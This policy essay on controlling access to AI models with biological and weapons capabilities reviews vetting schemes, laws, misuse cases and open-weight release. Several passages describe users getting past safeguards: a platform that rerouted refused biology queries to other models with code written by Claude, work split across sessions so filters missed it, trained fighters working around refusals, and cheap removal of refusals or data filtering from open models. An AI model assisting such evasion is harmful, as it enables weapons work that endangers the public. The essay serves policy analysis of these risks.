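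These measures help, but the academic plan covers only American universities, so it does nothing for the institutions that Carter and Butchello's experts were most worried about. OpenAI's biodefence programme accepts qualified applicants from any country and sponsors their access, but only for defensive projects such as detecting outbreaks. A virologist in Kenya who studies how viruses enter cells might not qualify for either, and would then have to apply as a paying organisation.

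If reviewers accept a good explanation in place of a publication record, they will admit more honest outsiders but also more impostors with a good story. Hosted access makes that risk easier to tolerate because the company can start an applicant it is unsure about on a weaker version, watch how they use it and expand their access later. OpenAI's Discovery tier, which combines a less capable model with closer monitoring, could work this way, although its customers still need a separate approval to move up.

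### Who decides whom to trust?

At present, companies mostly decide for themselves who gets access to restricted models. OpenAI can suspend a customer of its biology scheme "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. The contract mentions no independent appeal. A researcher might lose access because they broke the rules, because they were flagged by mistake, or because company policy changed, and may have no way to prove which.

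Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compares this with letting companies decide how much toxic waste to put in a child's drinking water. The comparison works better for decisions to release a dangerous model, which expose the public to risk, than for decisions to refuse a customer. But both kinds of decision give a private company power over people who did not choose it. The Democratic congressman Mark DeSaulnier also sees a role for the federal government.

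Two events in June 2026 showed how a government could control access to models. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 government-approved customers. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Both interventions were about cybersecurity, but a government could restrict access over biological risks in the same way.

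Nationality is a poor test of intentions. A ban on foreigners would exclude many scientists who work in American laboratories, and it would not have screened out Ivins, if he was guilty. The Los Angeles Times quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, as saying that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted government approval of its customers as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default.

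Government involvement would be easier to defend if officials set and published the criteria and heard appeals, while companies or universities decided individual applications. Applicants would know what they had to show, and a company could not quietly refuse a rival or a critic. Hard cases would still need human judgement, as they do under the rules on dangerous pathogens.

### Does any law require user vetting?

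The main laws on advanced AI require developers to manage catastrophic risks but largely let them choose how. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories to its safety chapter must assess whether their most capable models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, decide what level of risk they will accept, and apply suitable safeguards. The code gives limiting a model to vetted users as an example. Signatories are also expected to have independent evaluators test the models, with some exceptions, but the code doesn't specifically require anyone to audit how a company vets its customers.

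California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, though the law doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to check who their users are.

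California's law can still affect vetting indirectly, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to vet biologists before giving them a restricted model, the state can hold it to that promise. A company that never makes the promise has no such duty, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

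## What has happened when people sought weapons-related help from AI?

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon from start to finish. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished. Records of what people have asked models to do are therefore a useful addition to the trials. Most come from AI companies, which can see their users' requests, and a few from researchers and courts.

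The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five concern biology, six concern conventional weapons, and others include influence operations, fraud and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases does not show how common such misuse is. None of the biology or weapons cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

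### Five cases in biology

The people in the biology cases were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional limits on Claude's use. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because exposure could endanger them.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of fever and severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such research can help vaccine developers but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic was more suspicious than usual because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

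Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model, so the scientists may have obtained similar help elsewhere.

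Even Claude's refusal was incomplete. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped edit documents from the same research. The documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function, and they suggested that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Editing is much less useful to a virologist than help with designing experiments, but a filter that blocks the funding application and then allows the write-up is responding more to the wording of the request than to the research itself.

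Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher's plan included engineering viruses with features linked to airborne spread. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans. The project was at an early stage, but the researcher's files suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

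Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. These models helped plan studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments and edit the text. Anthropic had given its older models lighter safeguards because tests in 2025 showed they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic considers the help in this case mostly clerical and the uplift limited.

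That is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody knows what the researcher would have achieved without Claude. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often failed to spot bad advice from models of the same generation. A working virologist would spot more of it and could use the good advice, so the trial is a poor guide to how much a weak model helps such a researcher.

Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did far more for a scientist interested in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The scientist reached the model through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and what to do if something went wrong. The application described plans to use live viruses and a state-associated laboratory with high-containment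 facilities.

The classifiers allowed the request because the project aimed to weaken a virus. But knowing what weakens a virus also helps someone who wants to preserve or strengthen it. A research team could easily take weeks to write an application like this, so the speed is striking. The application is still only a plan, though, and good plans have been poor predictors of success in the laboratory. Faster planning matters more to an institute that already has the viruses, equipment and trained staff than to a novice with none of them.

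Two researchers who sought AI help with work on toxins met little resistance. One compiled an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and built a program to design new variants. The stated aim was painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also included molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. The other used computers to redesign a range of toxins and also worked on a protein from a dangerous haemorrhagic fever virus. Both belonged to state-supported research programmes.

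The second researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of the toxin and the viral proteins vague. That request could be a sign of weapons work, but scientists also hide details to protect unpublished results from competitors, so by itself it is weak evidence of either.

Anthropic's classifier let most of the toxin work through by design. It was meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and stopping experts from designing new molecules would also have blocked a good deal of drug research. Anthropic banned both researchers in May for evading its regional limits, and they might still be using Claude if they had worked in a country where it is available.

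### What the bans achieved

After investigating the chikungunya application, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and warned governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform again under new identities. Meanwhile, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code that the platform used to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

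A ban that lasts a few days barely delays a research programme that may run for years. The investigation was probably more useful than the ban, because through it Anthropic learned who the platform's customers were and was able to warn the company whose model was answering the refused questions. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see some dual-use research that even governments know nothing about. Companies therefore face an awkward choice, because when they ban a user they also stop learning what that user is doing.

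The regional limits seem to have worked worst. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic concluded that researchers connected with these states routinely evade its controls. If so, the limits inconvenience many harmless scientists and don't keep out the few Anthropic most wants to exclude.

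The 35 efforts include only those that Anthropic could detect and connect to an institution. Someone who concealed their employer well, or whose requests reached Claude through a service that kept no records, could easily be missing. The figure also excludes researchers who went straight to another company's model. If a second sweep found half as many efforts, that might mean that fewer such people were using Claude or that more of them had learned to hide.

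### Why Anthropic wants more than classifiers

Anthropic concludes from these cases that classifiers alone cannot protect advanced biology from misuse. In highly technical dual-use subjects, a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent. A filter broad enough to stop projects like the toxin designs also blocks people looking for medicines.

Sophisticated users present their work as ordinary science, and some may not know its real purpose, as was true of many Biopreparat employees. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that nobody announces "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to build a biological weapon. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Klein's team could not tell whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but was concerned that a military institution was doing it.

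Anthropic would keep filtering the most dangerous requests and offer its other advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access. It would check users' accounts and institutions and retain enough data to investigate suspected misuse.

The case against relying on classifiers is convincing, but it is less clear that trusted access would have kept these users out. They were real scientists, and at least some worked at credible institutions or had state grants. If an institution's endorsement were enough, several would probably have gained access. To exclude them, Anthropic would have to distrust the institution or its government.

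Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, favours doing that. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that their researchers should not have access to such capable models. His worry about those governments is reasonable, but barring their researchers would also exclude the scientists doing the ordinary work that made up most of Anthropic's sweep. These users had also evaded Anthropic's existing rule against serving certain regions. Vetting would help only if approved accounts were much harder to share or resell than ordinary ones.

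#### Whose word is it?

Weber reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication and called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, the US public health agency, also reviewed them and spoke of "bad actors". Both went further than Anthropic, which says it does not know what the scientists intended. They may be right, but the published facts do not establish it.

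Outsiders cannot check those facts either. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a complaint on X that the media had repeated Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold names, since the scientists may be innocent. It also benefits from the conclusion that users need vetting, because it sells access to the models. However, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that a banned operator returned within days, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to advertise its safeguards.

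An independent auditor who could read the conversations in confidence would settle some of this. For example, the auditor could check, without naming the researcher, whether Claude gave only clerical help in the bird flu case. Intent would remain uncertain, because Anthropic's reviewers have already read many of the same messages and could not determine it.

### Rockets, drones and procurement

The six conventional-weapons cases are less ambiguous. Four groups or individuals used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them, and two used it to buy goods or collect intelligence. Anthropic found three of these operations in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

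| Location | Project | What Claude contributed | How far the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A guided rocket and two missile programmes | Guidance software, research and code review | The group launched a rocket, apparently without success |
| China | A system to intercept torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software | The user prepared the documents for a defence manufacturer's approval |
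| Russia | A swarm of armed drones | Most of the core software | The developers tested it in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | About 16 modules | The user went through 12 versions and set the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Purchases of goods with civilian and military uses | Supplier searches, emails and tender documents | Some orders cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers |
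| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Analysis of public sources, briefings and a 23-page report | The user prepared briefings for senior officials |

A partly effective safeguard can still leave a determined user with substantial help, as the Yemeni group's case shows. Its members worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres and another family of missiles. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz infers from the context that its members belonged to the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

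Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The members concealed what the software was for, and no single session showed the whole programme. An honest approver faces the same difficulty when a project arrives in pieces. Steering a rocket involves much of the same work as steering a civilian aircraft, so a filter that checks one piece at a time will let some of the rocket work through.

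Within hours of the rocket test, the group returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. That gave Anthropic another chance to catch them, but it was also when a good answer would have helped the group most. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned it, but by then the members had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

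It is hard to say how much difference Claude made. According to Anthropic, the people developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and hardware, and used Claude mainly to write and refine software. If the group was the Houthis, they had been firing missiles for years before Claude existed. Claude may have saved them months of work or several engineers' wages, or it may have led them into mistakes that an experienced engineer would have avoided. Comparing their work with a similar project done without AI would help to separate these possibilities, but nobody has such a comparison.

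In the drone case, the developers designed drones to choose targets, including people, and decide when to detonate without human approval. Anthropic thinks they were a small freelance team rather than part of the Russian state, and could not confirm their claims of government funding. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who sampled one of those eight would have seen nothing unusual.

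The Russian buyer's requests for quotations and lists of suppliers also looked mundane. But the buyer's briefings to a director, which Claude helped write, openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. The AI provider had these briefings, while the suppliers received emails that hid the final customer. This is a good argument for letting AI providers and suppliers share warnings, although a provider would have to be careful about passing on a customer's private documents.

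Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives, so the cases provide little evidence of how its current filters would perform. The Chinese air defence researcher was also running a separate model on an internal network, and would still have had an AI model to use after losing access to Claude, even if a weaker one.

### Boko Haram's account of its own use

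AI companies' records rarely show what users did after closing the chatbot. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, investigated this by interviewing former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her July 2026 study, which drew on 57 interviews with 27 people.

Members of both main factions told her they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking for help with explosives, captured weapons and battlefield tactics, and reviewing attacks to see what had gone wrong. Previous research had mostly found jihadists using AI for propaganda, perhaps because that is the use outsiders can see.

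Both factions set up units to question the models, manage the accounts and pass advice to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions to their superiors. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists, including some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders to use the models. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

Boko Haram was therefore using a form of access control itself. A single account with an AI company may be used to ask questions for dozens of people, and the person typing may never handle a weapon. Banning the account would interrupt the unit's work, but its members would still have their training and their outside contacts, who also helped with accounts and subscriptions.

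The former members said the models sometimes refused to help with weapons and attacks, but trained users found ways around the refusals. One of them, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, claimed, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." That is probably an exaggeration, since others remembered refusals. Some answers may also have been wrong or too general to be useful.

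#### How far to believe it

No AI company has confirmed these accounts. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the 93-page study and found no platform records or forensic evidence connecting the group to the models. Juelich acknowledges she could not independently corroborate several claims. Former fighters may misremember, repeat what commanders told them or make the group sound more sophisticated than it was.

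Still, the testimony deserves some weight. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she heard about AI training and dedicated units from members of two rival factions. A company could test parts of her account by searching its logs for the places and periods the interviewees described. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence than finding a match, because the company may not have kept the relevant records.

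Even if the former members' testimony is accurate, it does not show how much AI helped the group. They credited AI with more powerful explosives and with teaching them to send smaller, better coordinated units into battle, but they could not know what they would have learned over the same years from experience, foreign trainers or the internet. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The group clearly did not need chatbots to kill on a large scale, since its insurgency is in its seventeenth year and has killed more than 35,000 people.

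Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is more likely to improve such groups' existing methods than to give them new weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, and says many claims in this field rest on speculation. Juelich's interviews partly address that problem because they describe use that people say they witnessed, and they fit the prediction of gradual improvement quite well.

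The safeguards that Boko Haram encountered were also older than today's. Modern Ghana dates the most recent interviews to mid-2025, while Premium Times puts them between 2025 and 2026. Either way, much of what the former members described happened before the companies introduced their 2026 filters, and Juelich did not test whether the same users could get past the new filters. Companies should at least test new safeguards against teams that share what they learn and keep trying for months, because one person testing for an afternoon is a poor substitute for a trained unit.

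Some former members were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, but the group's reported uses of AI have involved only conventional weapons. Its success in getting help with explosives is a reason to worry about safeguards in general, but it does not show that the group could obtain instructions for a biological weapon, let alone carry them out.

### Cases that reached the courts

Criminal investigations can connect a conversation with an AI to what someone did next, because police can search a suspect's home and devices and a defendant can challenge what they find. The best-known cases so far mostly concern conventional explosives, and many of the claims about AI's role are still allegations.

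Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) describes charges that India's National Investigation Agency filed over a car bombing at the Red Fort in Delhi that killed 11 people. The agency alleges that one of the accused, whom it describes as the in-house engineer of an al-Qaida offshoot, used ChatGPT to research improvised rockets and tested such devices in forests. If the court accepts these claims, they will be stronger evidence that ChatGPT helped him than a chat record alone, though he may have learned the important parts elsewhere.

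The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports on an explosion in California that killed one person and damaged several blocks. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes the bombing because someone allegedly used a chatbot to research explosive materials. Prosecutors charged a man with supplying material used in the bombing, which he could have done without a chatbot.

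Police in North Carolina arrested a woman in 2025 on suspicion of trying to murder her husband by putting drugs in his drink. An officer's affidavit accused her of asking ChatGPT about lethal drug combinations and several poisons, including the biological toxin ricin, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. The police did not accuse her of making ricin, and it was unclear which drugs had supposedly gone into the drink.

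Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that the husband has since sued OpenAI, with screenshots that allegedly show ChatGPT answering questions about a poisonous plant. According to his lawsuit, his wife had told the chatbot she was afraid he would poison her. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police for their investigation, but its statement does not make clear whether it noticed the conversations before the police did.

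## What can access control do once a model can be downloaded?

Anthropic could investigate and ban the scientists, rocket builders and drone developers in its September report because their requests passed through its computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that such oversight is much harder with open-weight models. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer doesn't see their requests and usually doesn't know who has a copy. Access control therefore has to happen mostly before release.

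A downloaded model works without an account, so the developer can't ban people who misuse it. The user's computer may keep a log, but the developer can't read it and the user can delete it. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training and switch off any separate filter that came with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an open release can undermine the safeguards on those too.

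One skilled person can strip an open model of its refusals and share the altered copy, which a novice then only has to find. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open models are "effectively meaningless". That is slightly too strong, since many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them.

Most people would have to rent computers to run the largest models, so the companies renting them out could add another check by verifying their customers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Verifying customers would do little against a state or a well-funded group with its own machines, and smaller models, which more people can run on their own computers,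 keep improving.

### How capable are open models in biology?

Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND recently tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. In a RAND interview, Guerra calls the models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available. Her team also found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and she thinks many capable actors could do it. She is unsure whether anyone will ever build safeguards that resist tampering.

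Guerra gives no scores in the interview, and "quite comparable" could describe a model that equals the best closed one or trails it by several months. The difference matters a great deal for a policy that relies on delay.

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, as an attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That version still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier.

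*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports a small gap on at least one test: the open model gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well. These results suggest that closed models had only a short lead in biology at the time. They don't prove that the open models were dangerous, because the novices who had o3 in the 2025 laboratory trial finished no more often than the internet group.

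An open model's refusals at release are a poor guide to what users will get from it, so OpenAI was right to test what a determined user could turn its model into. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model with twelve open ones, partly accounts for this by also scoring one biology test with refusals excluded. The adjusted score is more informative about a model without safeguards, but it could be too high because the questions a model refuses may be harder than the rest.

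Biological design tools are a bigger problem for access control because so many are already open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to get, which suggests that developers have rarely based release decisions on misuse risk.

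Drug companies keep many of their tools and data private for commercial reasons. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities. Academics have good reasons to publish them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees took years to start rewarding open software and that most still wouldn't consider a restricted release a comparable achievement.

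### How much time does a restriction buy?

If an open model will soon match a restricted one, the restriction only delays access to that capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Zhang reports an earlier Epoch estimate of six months to a year. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

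OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the four-month estimate held for biology, people could download an equally capable model in about January 2027 and remove its refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 differs from Astra mainly in refusing less, so the laboratories that OpenAI vets to use it would then have little that unvetted people could not get. With a seven-month lag, this would happen in April 2027, and with a one-year lag, in September 2027.

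If open models lag four months behind, a company with early access to a model that finds security flaws may have time to repair many of them before attackers have anything similar. Biological defences usually take longer, since people have to develop and test vaccines, and governments have to pass laws on DNA orders. The results of the laboratory trial appeared about six months after it ended, so with a four-month lag, open models would have caught up with the tested models before the public knew how much the tested models had helped.

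Companies can keep the best model from the public by restricting each new one, but the models that anyone can download keep improving too. If reliable help with a known virus is dangerous, restriction delays public access to that help by a few months, and restricting later models does not extend the delay.

The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the general lag, which is an average over many tasks. Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day of its release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), but its developer, Moonshot, says it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Open developers may put less effort into biology than into coding, which has more customers, and that would lengthen the lag. But Anthropic left some of the relevant biology out of Claude Opus 5's training, so a rival has less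 to catch up with. Many biological design tools have no lag, because their developers publish them immediately.

The lag also depends on a few companies still publishing their best models. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary. If China's leading developers stopped releasing weights, American restrictions would stay effective for longer. RAND (2026) warns that several measures in its layered strategy lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

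### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means sending a strong model a large number of questions and training a weaker model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone with enough access to ask the questions can also copy a competitor's model this way, without having its weights.

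Anthropic claims that a model's safeguards do not carry over to a copy trained on its answers. This is plausible, because classifiers are separate programs that such training does not reproduce. The copy could learn to refuse if its training data included refusals, but a developer who wanted a more useful model could leave them out. However, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since the copies compete with its products. Developers who distil a model can also add their own safeguards, although others can remove these if the developers publish the weights.

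Access control can slow distillation by limiting how much each customer can ask and looking for groups of accounts that send questions in bulk. Anthropic's experience with regional limits is discouraging, since the operator of the platform it banned returned within days. But copying millions of answers takes far more traffic than writing one grant application, so it should be easier to notice.

The filters on dangerous subjects may help more, because a developer cannot copy answers that the model never gives. Anthropic redirects most biology requests from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, so someone collecting answers through the public service would mostly get the weaker model's biology. This is one reason to expect a longer lag in biology than in coding. The copy could still acquire some of Fable's general reasoning and learn biology from published papers.

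### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is more ambitious than training a model to refuse, because someone who removes the model's refusals should still get less help from it. The developers of two well-known biological design tools have tried this, excluding many viral proteins from the open version of ESM3 and the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2. Both models became worse at tasks involving viruses.

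The most thorough test so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and Oxford, trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they could compare a model trained on viral proteins with one that wasn't. Earlier work on Evo 2 lacked this comparison, so nobody knew how well the model would have performed without data filtering.

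One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's ranking of the mutations and the ranking from laboratory experiments. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. For all other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both kinds of model. Excluding viral proteins from training therefore reduced how much larger models improved on those proteins, with almost no effect on their improvement on others.

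But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, the retroviruses, which includes HIV, and some other families showed almost none. A developer who reported only the average could give a false impression of safety, since the average is a poor guide to the loss for the particular viruses that worry biosecurity experts.

Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. Costs were of the same order in similar tests on other models.

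| Model | What its developers left out | Computing needed to restore the lost ability |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model with 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | $47 to $79, as Maiwald and colleagues found |
| Evo 2, a genome model | Genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants | Less than an hour on one AI chip, according to Scale AI |
| Language model with 6.9 billion parameters | Text on dual-use biology | Less than $100, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate from another team's results |

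The computing needed to restore performance rose faster than the size of the protein models. The largest had 20 times as many parameters as the middle one and needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing. If that trend continued, reversing the exclusion in a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost perhaps $10,000 to $70,000. This is a crude extrapolation from a few small models, but it suggests that reversing the exclusion in a large model could be too expensive for many individuals but still affordable for an organised group.

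Restoring an ability does not necessarily make a model dangerous. Chan and colleagues report that when another team retrained Evo 2 on the excluded viruses, it gained only a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The unfiltered models may not have been very good at such tasks either. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, found signs that Evo 2 had some of the relevant knowledge even without retraining, perhaps inferred from related material.

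Language models can also get around the exclusion by reading the excluded information in a document. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. Many models can now search the web for such documents. A model that doesn't know the subject may use them less well than one that does, just as human experts search better than beginners, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on large models.

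Excluding dangerous data from training is still worthwhile for tools that don't need it. Undoing the exclusion takes far more computing than undoing refusal training. It also takes suitable data and some skill in training models, and these requirements would stop some novices. Researchers are also working on confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model that the developer can remove before release. The developer could then publish the reduced version and host the complete one for vetted users, without training two models.

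### Biosecurity Data Levels

The $80 pays only for computing. The user also needs the excluded data, so limiting access to it could make the exclusion much harder to reverse. In the journal *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed limiting access through Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), which are modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to decide what precautions an experiment needs.

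The scheme has five tiers, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. A dataset's tier depends on how much it could help an AI model gain worrying abilities, and each tier adds controls to those of the tier below. Bloomfield and colleagues want the vast majority of biological data to stay open. They would concentrate the controls on new data about viruses, especially data from experiments that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. A list of a virus's genes is much less useful for giving a model these abilities than measurements of what happens when the genes change.

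Medical researchers already work under similar rules. Bloomfield and colleagues point to All of Us, an American collection of health and genetic data, and to OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse English patients' records without taking copies away. A virologist could likewise train a vaccine model inside a secure system without downloading the data. But the model would have learned from that data, so publishing its weights could undo much of the protection. Models trained on restricted data would therefore need restrictions too, as with the hosted tools in the NTI framework.

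Focusing on new data is realistic, because nobody can recall the viral sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied. But it means Biosecurity Data Levels would not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues, who restored their models with sequences from a public database. The scheme would help later, if future models depend on experimental results that nobody has yet published.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that access controls conflict with scientists' need to share data quickly and widely during outbreaks. Scientists studying a new virus would produce the measurements that the upper tiers are meant to protect, just when the most people could use them to save lives. Officials could agree in advance on who may relax the controls and for how long, but data that many laboratories downloaded in an emergency would probably stay in circulation afterwards.

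### Testing before an irreversible release

Developers that publish a model's weights can't correct a mistake afterward, as they could if they hosted the model, so they have to get the decision right beforehand. Few seem to do the necessary tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. The developers followed all four of the paper's recommended testing practices for only one family, and none of them for most. These are the researchers' own standards, and some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but the result is still poor.

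Better testing would help only up to a point. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian parliament that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang recommends that developers at least state what attacker they assume, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time.

Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already get. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. It works less well for a series of releases. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

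*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each model's degree of openness on a risk assessment, rather than choosing between fully open and fully closed. A developer could, for example, host a new model for several months, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. The developer would lose some of the attention that comes with an immediate release, but honest users could try the model in the meantime.

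### Is open release worth the risk?

Guerra calls open models central to the AI ecosystem because they support research and free their users from dependence on a supplier. That independence became more valuable in June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline to comply with an American directive against foreign users. No company or government can withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. A virologist in Kenya who doesn't qualify for OpenAI's academic plan could run an open model without anyone's permission, if she had access to the necessary computers.

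Open weights also let outsiders examine a model closely, which they can rarely do with a closed one. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay mostly about misuse, accepts that this helps safety researchers outside the AI companies and so reduces the risk of people losing control of AI. A company could provide some of that benefit without a public release by giving selected researchers access to the weights, but it would then decide who scrutinizes its model.

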